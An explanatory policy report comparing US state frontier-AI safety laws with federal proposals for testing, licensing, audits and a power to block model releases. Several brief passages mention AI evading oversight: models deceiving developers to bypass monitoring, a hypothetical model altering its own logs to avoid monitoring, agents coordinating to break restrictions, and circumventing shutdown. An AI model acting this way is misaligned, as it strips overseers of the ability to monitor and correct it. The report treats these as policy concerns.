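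Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually happened
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
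- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a reportable incident only if someone gets hurt. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a theft that increased the risk of critical harm. Because SB 53 defines incidents so narrowly, it is also unclear whether the law covered the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

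Every three months by default, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries and the incident reports are confidential.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for warning the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

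The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. Smaller frontier developers must publish reports and disclose incidents, but this part of the law sets no fine if they don't.

SB 53 also gives the Attorney General no power to ask a court to stop the release of a dangerous model. California's general unfair competition law lets courts halt unlawful business practices, and the Attorney General might try to use it. But the state would need to show that the company had broken a rule, and SB 53 has no rule against releasing a dangerous model.

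### How New York's law lost its ban on dangerous releases

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, would have barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain causes. The Attorney General could have sought court orders and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

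Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to change it. New York governors often sign bills on this condition, and a second bill then amends the law before it takes effect. Hochul signed the second bill in March 2026. It replaced the main text with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word.

The revised act dropped the ban on dangerous releases, the Attorney General's power to seek court orders under the act, and the duty to record tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also stopped covering models trained on the output of a larger frontier model, which the original had included if the computing cost more than $5 million. Such training is one of the main ways to make a small model unusually capable, so the deletion widened the gap that Newsom had complained about in California.

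The amended version from the New York State Senate (2026) is still somewhat stricter than SB 53. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, again only for large developers. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system, and large developers will pay for it. The office can also write rules that require more reporting or publication, so New York could expand its disclosure duties without new legislation.

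New York's law bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement only covers details such as the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and it must be renewed every two years. The rule resembles a licence, but the law doesn't require the office that receives the statement to judge whether the model is safe. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

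These state laws don't apply to most businesses that use AI. A company that only builds an app on another company's model is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### Illinois adds outside auditors

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law borrows heavily from California and New York, but it also requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. No other state requires this. The law's first provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties to have a safety plan and an audit begin a year later, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports.

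The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the part of the law on safety plans and makes recommendations, according to DLA Piper (2026). Audits are yearly and not tied to releases, so a company could launch several models between them. An auditor may well find that a company skipped tests it had promised to run, but the law doesn't require the auditor's agreement before a launch.

According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, though the developer still hires the auditor. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General can request the report itself, so they may learn much more than the public.

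California has considered a different use of private inspectors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would have required people who carry out AI audits under state law to enroll with a state agency, and would have given the public a way to report misconduct by auditors. Lawmakers amended both bills, so the early versions are only a rough guide to the later ones.

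### The laws compared

| | SB 1047, California (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties for large ones |
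| Duties before or at release | Safety protocol, tests and safeguards; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Safety plan and public report | Safety plan, public report and a disclosure statement on file | Public report and disclosure statement; safety plan from 2028 |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit from 2026 | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
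| Enforcement | Attorney General could seek court orders, damages and fines of up to 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training compute | Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation | Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Attorney General and emergency agency receive incident reports and can demand the audit report |
| Start | Never took effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |

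None of the three laws on the books requires a government test or a government's approval before release.

The three states' laws also affect how companies operate elsewhere in the country. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). A company is unlikely to write separate safety plans for different states, which is why Davis Wright Tremaine called the laws a de facto national standard. That standard covers only disclosure, and it could end if Congress overrides the laws.

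### One company's release in 2027

Larkfield is an imaginary AI company in San Francisco. It had $600 million in revenue in 2026, so it counts as a large frontier developer throughout 2027. In February it finishes training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and it wants to sell the model nationwide in April.

Larkfield must publish a safety plan for California and New York. It must also file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois and pay its share of the New York office's costs, but none of these requirements involves showing anyone the model.

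In March, Larkfield's tests show that the model gives a chemistry student useful but incomplete help with making a nerve agent. The company's plan calls for extra safeguards if a model gives "expert-level" help. After some debate, the staff decide that the model's help falls just short of that level. No state official reviews their decision. Larkfield has to summarise the assessment and its result in the public report, and it may not mislead people about the risk. It can redact details that would help someone make the weapon. It publishes the report and launches the model on the same morning.

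In May, an engineer discovers that the model has been altering its own activity logs during ordinary use, apparently to avoid the company's monitoring. Larkfield must decide whether this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If so, it must report the incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline, as Wilson Sonsini notes, although it is less clear whether that duty starts in 2027 or 2028. If the company honestly and reasonably concludes that the risk is not materially higher, it doesn't have to report the incident. Neither the California nor the New York law requires it to take the model offline.

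If Larkfield was required to report the incident and missed both deadlines, the fines for a first violation in each state could total $2 million, about a third of one percent of its revenue. The bad publicity would probably cost it more than the fines.

If Larkfield had only $400 million in revenue, it would still have to report incidents and publish the basic facts about its model. It would not need a safety plan or have to publish its risk assessments, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

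The first outside check on Larkfield comes in 2028, when Illinois law requires it to hire an auditor. By then its customers will have been using the model for at least eight months.

### Enforcement so far

So far, only California could have penalized a developer, because the New York and Illinois duties have not started. The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's own safety plan required safeguards to keep the model from acting on its own against the company's wishes, and that OpenAI had not added them.

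OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the plan's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The accusation came from a watchdog, not a court, but the dispute shows that a law requiring companies to follow their own plans may be hard to enforce when those plans are vague.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell how well the law is working, because incident reports, internal risk summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state is due to start publishing anonymised summaries of the incidents and whistleblower reports on 1 January 2027, a year after the law took effect. New York's first summary is due a year later.

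## The case for government testing and approval before release

Larkfield's own staff decided that its model's help with a nerve agent fell just short of "expert-level", and the company launched the model. Supporters of approval before release think that someone who does not profit from the launch should make that decision, and that the developer should first have to prove that the model is safe enough to release.

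Bills that promise "government testing" often don't require government approval before release. Some would make developers hand over their models but let them release the models whatever the tests found. At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would halt the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules for it.

### Why wait for permission

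The argument begins with the size of the possible harm, much of which would fall on people who had never used the product. Stuart Russell told AP in December that the companies themselves see a good chance that human life will end if they build superintelligence. "It's comparable to playing Russian roulette," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. These numbers are guesses, but it is hard to think of another industry whose leaders give such odds about their own product and still decide for themselves when to sell it.

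Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at leading AI companies, explained in *Frontier AI Regulation* why it may be too late to act once harm appears. Dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, sometimes only after release, when users find new ways to prompt a model or connect it to other tools. Developers cannot reliably keep a released model from doing harm, because people keep finding ways around the safeguards. Once a model's weights are published or stolen, the developer cannot recall them. The group proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report so that regulators know what companies are building, and some way to enforce compliance. They treated licensing as one option for enforcement and did not claim it was free of risks.

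The developer of a new model knows more about it than anyone else, including which tests were skipped. But every week of extra testing gives its rivals time to catch up, and a cautious company may release early because it expects the others to. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies in complaining that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. The groups asked Congress to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards, and called for more examination of models before deployment, including deployment inside the company.

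In theory, the threat of lawsuits could make a company careful without government testing or approval. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, explains when lawsuits fail to do this. One case is when a company cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a company worth $300 billion expects to earn $1 billion from a release that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, ten times the profit. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $300 million. If it cares only about money, it goes ahead. The company's expected loss will be far below the expected harm whenever the worst possible harm is much larger than the company's worth.

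Shavell also thought lawsuits worked better than rules when companies understood the risks much better than officials did, because badly informed officials write bad rules. AI developers understand their models far better than any official does. Supporters of approval rely on this point, but it could also count against them. The supporters' best answer comes from the history of drug regulation.

### What drug approval shows

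*Reputation and Power* (2010), by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, is the standard history of the FDA's power over drugs. The FDA runs few of the trials it relies on. Companies pay for them and design them to satisfy the agency, because they cannot sell a drug without its approval. A regulator that can refuse approval can therefore start out knowing much less than the company and still get the information it needs.

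Congress gave the FDA this power in two stages. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing whether it was poisonous, and it killed more than 100 people. Selling an untested drug was legal. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object within a set time, normally 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

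In 1960 the FDA examiner Frances Kelsey received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative. She found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the review period each time. She did not yet know that the drug caused birth defects. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had made that link. Thalidomide harmed thousands of children around the world but very few in the United States, where it had never gone on sale, although the company had given samples to doctors. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it.

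Kelsey's decision is probably the best argument for approval. She stopped a dangerous product without having to show what was wrong with it. A court would have needed evidence of danger, most of which did not exist yet.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose two experts look at Larkfield's chemistry tests, and one thinks a student could make the nerve agent with the model's help while the other doubts it. Whoever had the burden of proof would probably lose, whether that was the state trying to show that the model was dangerous or Larkfield trying to show that it was safe. Few cases involving well-understood products are this uncertain, but many involving frontier models are, so the burden of proof would decide a large share of frontier-model cases.

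In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, looked at how much of this would carry over to AI. It credited the FDA with helping to build knowledge of how drugs work and how to test them. That matters for AI because the main complaint about testing it is that the science is immature. A regulator that demands evidence also creates a market for better tests. But the institute pointed out that the FDA depends on doctors, insurers and others to notice problems it missed. Few outsiders play that role for AI models.

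Carpenter himself thinks a simple copy of the drug system would fit frontier AI badly. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell defined approval regulation as a licence that depends at least partly on the results of required experiments, and described several problems with applying it to frontier AI. The product is hard to define because developers keep changing models and other companies build on them. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms. The risks can spread from one user to many other people, and several companies may share responsibility for a single system. They thought better tests and experience with lighter rules could solve some of these problems over time.

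The FDA's approach to drug approval would be hard to apply to general-purpose AI models. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a particular use, which is why it approves cancer drugs with side effects it would not accept in a headache pill. A general-purpose model can help with homework, programming and chemistry, so a regulator would have to weigh the benefits and risks of all its uses together, or else consider only the worst dangers and ignore the benefits.

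Supporters disagree about how much proof to demand. Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent system. He calls it the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered the odds that the first atomic bomb test would set fire to the atmosphere. Nobody can calculate this probability for an AI model with any confidence today, so a regulator who required it would in effect ban the model.

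The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, has also proposed a more workable standard. It wants the most advanced general-purpose systems to be licensed, and developers to have to prove that a system is suitable for release. Government or government-accredited auditors could prohibit a release if they found a "significant unresolved risk" to the public. An official could apply that standard without calculating a probability, though the decision would depend heavily on what counts as resolved.

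### From a licence to a testing programme

Licensing once had support from the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he favored creating an agency to license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. The subcommittee's leaders were Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. By 2025 Altman had turned against government approval before release.

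In September 2023 the two senators published a one-page framework for an AI law. An independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and developers of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to test its models before deployment, manage their risks and report incidents. The framework never became law.

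Five other senators introduced a narrower bill in December 2024. It covered only extreme chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan. The new office would have tested frontier models before deployment, according to ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. The bill expired a few weeks later, when that Congress ended.

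Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with a bill that would require testing but not a licence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons and has long experience with classified research. Anyone developing a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, give the department the system's code, training data, weights and details of how it was trained.

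The department would offer classified tests, in which experts as skilled as sophisticated attackers would try to break the system's safeguards. They would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, use as a weapon by terrorists or foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and attempts by the system to deceive its operators. The list also includes significant damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market, harms that a laboratory test could hardly measure. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks.

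A developer that did not take part could not deploy its system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. Over a year, that is at least $365 million, more than half of Larkfield's revenue. The state fines for failing to report an incident are far smaller.

But the ban on deployment applies only to developers that refuse to cooperate, so a model that does badly in the tests could still go on sale. Larkfield could give the department everything it requested, receive a report warning that its model gives expert help with nerve agents, and launch the model the next morning. It could also launch before the report arrived. According to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), developers would submit information before deploying their technology, but the bill requires this only on request.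 The bill also does not cover internal deployment, because it defines "deploy" as giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody.

The sponsors presented the programme as a way to find out which rules are needed. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The programme would also prepare options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

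*Review*, an October 2025 post on the security regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News, called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that was certain to turn into active regulation. The fines would make it more than a study. But Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could refuse to approve a model, and the bill would provide no new money for the programme. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a June 2026 copy of the bill's record, still listed its September 2025 referral to committee as the latest action. The bill will expire in January with this Congress's other unfinished bills.

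Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a similar duty in July 2026 but put the National Security Agency in charge. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require a developer to give the agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A developer that broke the rule would have seven days to withdraw the model and provide access before facing fines starting at $100,000 a day. Following the agency's advice would be voluntary, so the bill would guarantee the government early access to a model but not the power to block its release. Trump's June order already provides for early access, but only if the developer agrees.

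### The Senate talks on a power to block

The negotiations most likely to produce a real veto involved three senators: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. In July they were close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*. Anthropic wanted companies to be required to disclose risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek or issue orders against it and its competitors. The company had said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process, so it seems to have objected more to the form of the power than to the idea. The Commerce Department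 had also just used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Pressure on them was growing, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had just quit. One of his reasons was that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" within a few years, according to Rozen (2026) in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*.

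The draft's main terms became public in mid-September, though the text did not. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised the Reuters reporting. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

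The senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This resembles the drug law of 1938 more than the law of 1962, because the developer might have to show its evidence but could go ahead if officials did nothing. In a court challenge, the government might lose most of the uncertain cases if it had to prove that a model was dangerous. But if the company had to prove that the model was safe, or if judges deferred heavily to officials, the power to block a release would be close to a requirement for government approval.

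Supporters of approval see another weakness in a duty of care. Courts often judge what is reasonable partly by what other companies in the industry do, so if every developer rushes its testing, rushed testing may look reasonable. This is one reason for a public body to write the standards, as the coalition behind the September letter asked.

Senators left Washington for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Democrats then won control of Congress, so Thune and Cruz will lose their current posts in January. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, could return as its chair. In October she proposed federal safety standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, continuous testing by government and independent experts, and independent audits to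 verify that developers meet the federal safeguards before releasing a model. The audits would give auditors something close to a veto over releases. So far, Cantwell has published her proposals as a framework rather than a bill.

### A halt until the rules exist

The strictest proposal is Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. When they announced it on 3 September, Casar complained that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Food trucks need a permit to operate. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised in some form to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, but the sponsors claimed that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. They also pointed out that OpenAI had needed nearly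 two weeks to discover that its agents had coordinated to break its restrictions in July.

The bill, introduced on 23 September, would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting around shutdown commands. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

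People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced closure. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI.

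Companies can normally go ahead while an agency spends years writing its rules. The bill's pause would make them wait, which would give them a reason to help set up the department quickly instead of obstructing it. But the pause could go on indefinitely if Congress didn't fund the department or a President left it without a leader. People who think the current race is likely to end in catastrophe consider this risk acceptable. Others would see the pause as a way to ban advanced AI without voting for a permanent ban.

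| Proposal | Models covered | Before release | Can the government say no? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal framework, 2023 | Models such as GPT-4, and high-risk uses | Developer needs a licence | Yes, by refusing the licence | Not specified |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Above 10^26 operations | Developer joins federal testing and hands over materials on request | Only to developers that do not take part | At least $1 million a day |
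| Warner bill, July 2026 | Models that perform highly at dangerous tasks | 21 days' access for the National Security Agency | No, if the developer gives access | At least $100,000 a day |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft, September 2026 | The most advanced models | Duty of care; testing rules unsettled | Yes, but the company can go to court | Not public |
| Cantwell framework, October 2026 | Systems capable of catastrophic harm | Independent audit against federal standards | Unclear | Not specified |
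| Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026 | Advanced AI, with superintelligence banned | Federal approval, after a pause | Yes | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |

### Where to draw the line

The obvious objection to the Sanders-Casar ban is that its scope is unclear. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet this definition. By the time they introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar had narrowed the definition to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to their release in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

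This still leaves open whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert, and how to count the domains. The definition also covers systems able to destroy or disempower humanity, an ability no one can test directly. A tester would have to guess from more limited abilities, such as hacking or persuasion. Courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair warning of what it forbids, and here a 20-year prison sentence could depend on the meaning of "most". Developers often don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it.

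Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill defines superintelligence more narrowly. A system would have to work by itself for long stretches in open-ended situations, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that could defeat human control. The bill uses this definition only to tell the government what to study, so a mistake in the definition would matter much less.

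Supporters of the ban can reply that Congress often writes a broad rule and lets an agency fill in the details. The 1962 drug law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" of whether a drug works, and the FDA did not define this standard in detail until 1970. The same approach could work for AI approval. The argument is weaker for a criminal ban that might apply before the department has filled in any details, though Congress could fix this by delaying the penalties.

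A compute threshold is much clearer. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and an official can check the estimate against the number of chips and how long they ran. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute.

Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations can give dangerous help with a nerve agent. The law applies to it because its training exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a developer can reach the same ability with about 1.7 × 10^26 operations after one year and about 5.6 × 10^25 after two. After about a year and a half, a developer can train an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the law will not apply to it.

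A threefold yearly improvement is realistic. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or a 2.8-fold improvement per year. Their estimates ranged from 5 to 14 months, so the model in the example could fall below the line after anywhere from one year to almost three. They measured how well models predict text, so the rate for dangerous chemistry could be quite different.

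A fixed line can still give the government early warning. The first model with a new ability will often be large, and testing it would show officials what smaller models will be able to do a year or two later. They could use that time to tighten controls on chemicals or fix vulnerable software. But the line would not keep the ability itself under control for long.

Congress could also let an agency lower the compute threshold. To keep up with threefold annual gains, the threshold would have to fall from 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25 within two years. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill lets the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but Congress must approve it by joint resolution. That requires a vote of both chambers and normally the President's signature, which makes it nearly as hard as passing a new law. An agency that could act alone would be faster, but each cut would cover more developers,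 including smaller ones and some whose models are harmless.

The other reply is to define models by what they can do. Warner's bill covers any model that performs at a high level, or could be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A board of officials and outside experts would decide which abilities count. This definition doesn't go out of date when training gets cheaper. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether the bill covers it, and the words "could be modified" might cover a lot of ordinary models that a determined expert could make dangerous.

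Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, suggest using compute only as a first filter. Developers above a compute threshold would have to examine their models more closely, and the results would help decide which further duties apply. This is probably the most practical arrangement for large developers. But it does little about a small company that, two years from now, trains a model with 5.6 × 10^25 operations and never tests it for dangerous chemistry capabilities. Because the company would be below the threshold, it would have no duty to run those tests, and no official would know that the model existed until it was on sale.

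## The case for disclosure, outside audits and a limited power to stop a model

A regulator who must approve every model needs a standard for judging them, and many people who want binding rules for frontier AI think nobody has a good one yet. Until someone does, they would make companies disclose how they handle the worst risks, have outsiders check the companies' work, and let the government stop a model only when the danger is grave and imminent.

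Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing, as Saxena reported. The bills that take this approach still differ on who chooses the auditors, what happens if a company ignores them, and who can order a model stopped.

### Why disclosure comes first

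Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI. He argues that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He would rather have the government license competing private verifiers, who could improve their tests as models change. The Foundation for American Innovation, which complained in June about unofficial preapproval of models, likes the idea because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, which Congress can take years to amend.

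American law has chosen disclosure over approval before. In the early twentieth century, many states let officials block share sales they thought unfair to investors. The Securities Act of 1933 instead required companies to publish detailed information about their business and its risks, without asking federal officials to decide whether the shares were a good buy. Some states kept their approval systems, and in 1980 Massachusetts regulators stopped residents from buying shares in Apple's first public offering because they thought the price was too high. Officials who had to approve AI models would sometimes make similar mistakes, and they would probably be blamed more for a disaster they allowed than for a useful product they delayed.

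Disclosure suits shares better than it suits AI, though. Investors have a reason to read the disclosures, because they lose their own money if they choose badly. The victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would have no such choice, and reading the developer's safety plan would not protect them. So supporters of this approach mostly don't rely on disclosure alone.

Disclosure also produces some of the evidence officials would need to write a later standard. If every developer had to report when it lost control of a model, officials would learn which safeguards fail and how often. They now depend largely on what companies choose to tell them.

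### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Its safety rules applied to developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish a safety plan and, before releasing a model, disclose which risks they had assessed, what they found and what they did about it. Licensed independent auditors, with full access to records, staff and systems, would have checked every six months whether developers were following their plans. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

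The draft's daily fines would have mattered much more to a large company than the fines in state law. A company that broke one rule for 90 days could have owed $90 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. But the transparency and audit rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Obernolte and Trahan then split up the package and put the main safety rules in a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill divides developers into tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report when it releases the model and tell the government about serious incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years, would also need a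 safety plan and a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation.

The low revenue threshold closes a gap in the state laws, which let a company spend billions on a dangerous model and escape most duties because it has few customers. But the top tier leaves out some companies that the states treat as large. If the imaginary company Larkfield keeps earning $600 million a year, it takes in $1.8 billion over three years. It would need a yearly audit if it spent enough on AI, but it would never need a verifier, even if its model gave expert help with a nerve agent.

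The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan can pass. The verifier judges whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough, including for models that the company uses only internally. The verifier must report at least every six months, and it sends each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company doesn't see the final version first. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for safety plans.

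The bill also defines incidents more broadly than California does. A company would have to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt.

### How good is good enough

Verifiers would judge whether a company's safeguards keep each model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The FDA similarly weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects. This standard would not require proof that a model is perfectly safe, which no developer could give.

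Weighing benefits against risks could also permit a lot of danger. Suppose a model is likely to bring $200 billion in benefits, and the only catastrophe it could cause would do $10 trillion in damage. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of the catastrophe is below 2%, because 2% of $10 trillion is $200 billion. Few people would board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing. The people who benefit may also not be the ones who would suffer the catastrophe. In practice, the result would depend on the verifier's guess at the probability, since the benefits are easier to estimate from sales and surveys. The Under Secretary could insist on stricter safety plans, but the bill's basic standard would still be a comparison of benefits and risks.

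The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its compute threshold but not lower it. The threshold would have to fall to keep up with more efficient training, and only Congress could lower it.

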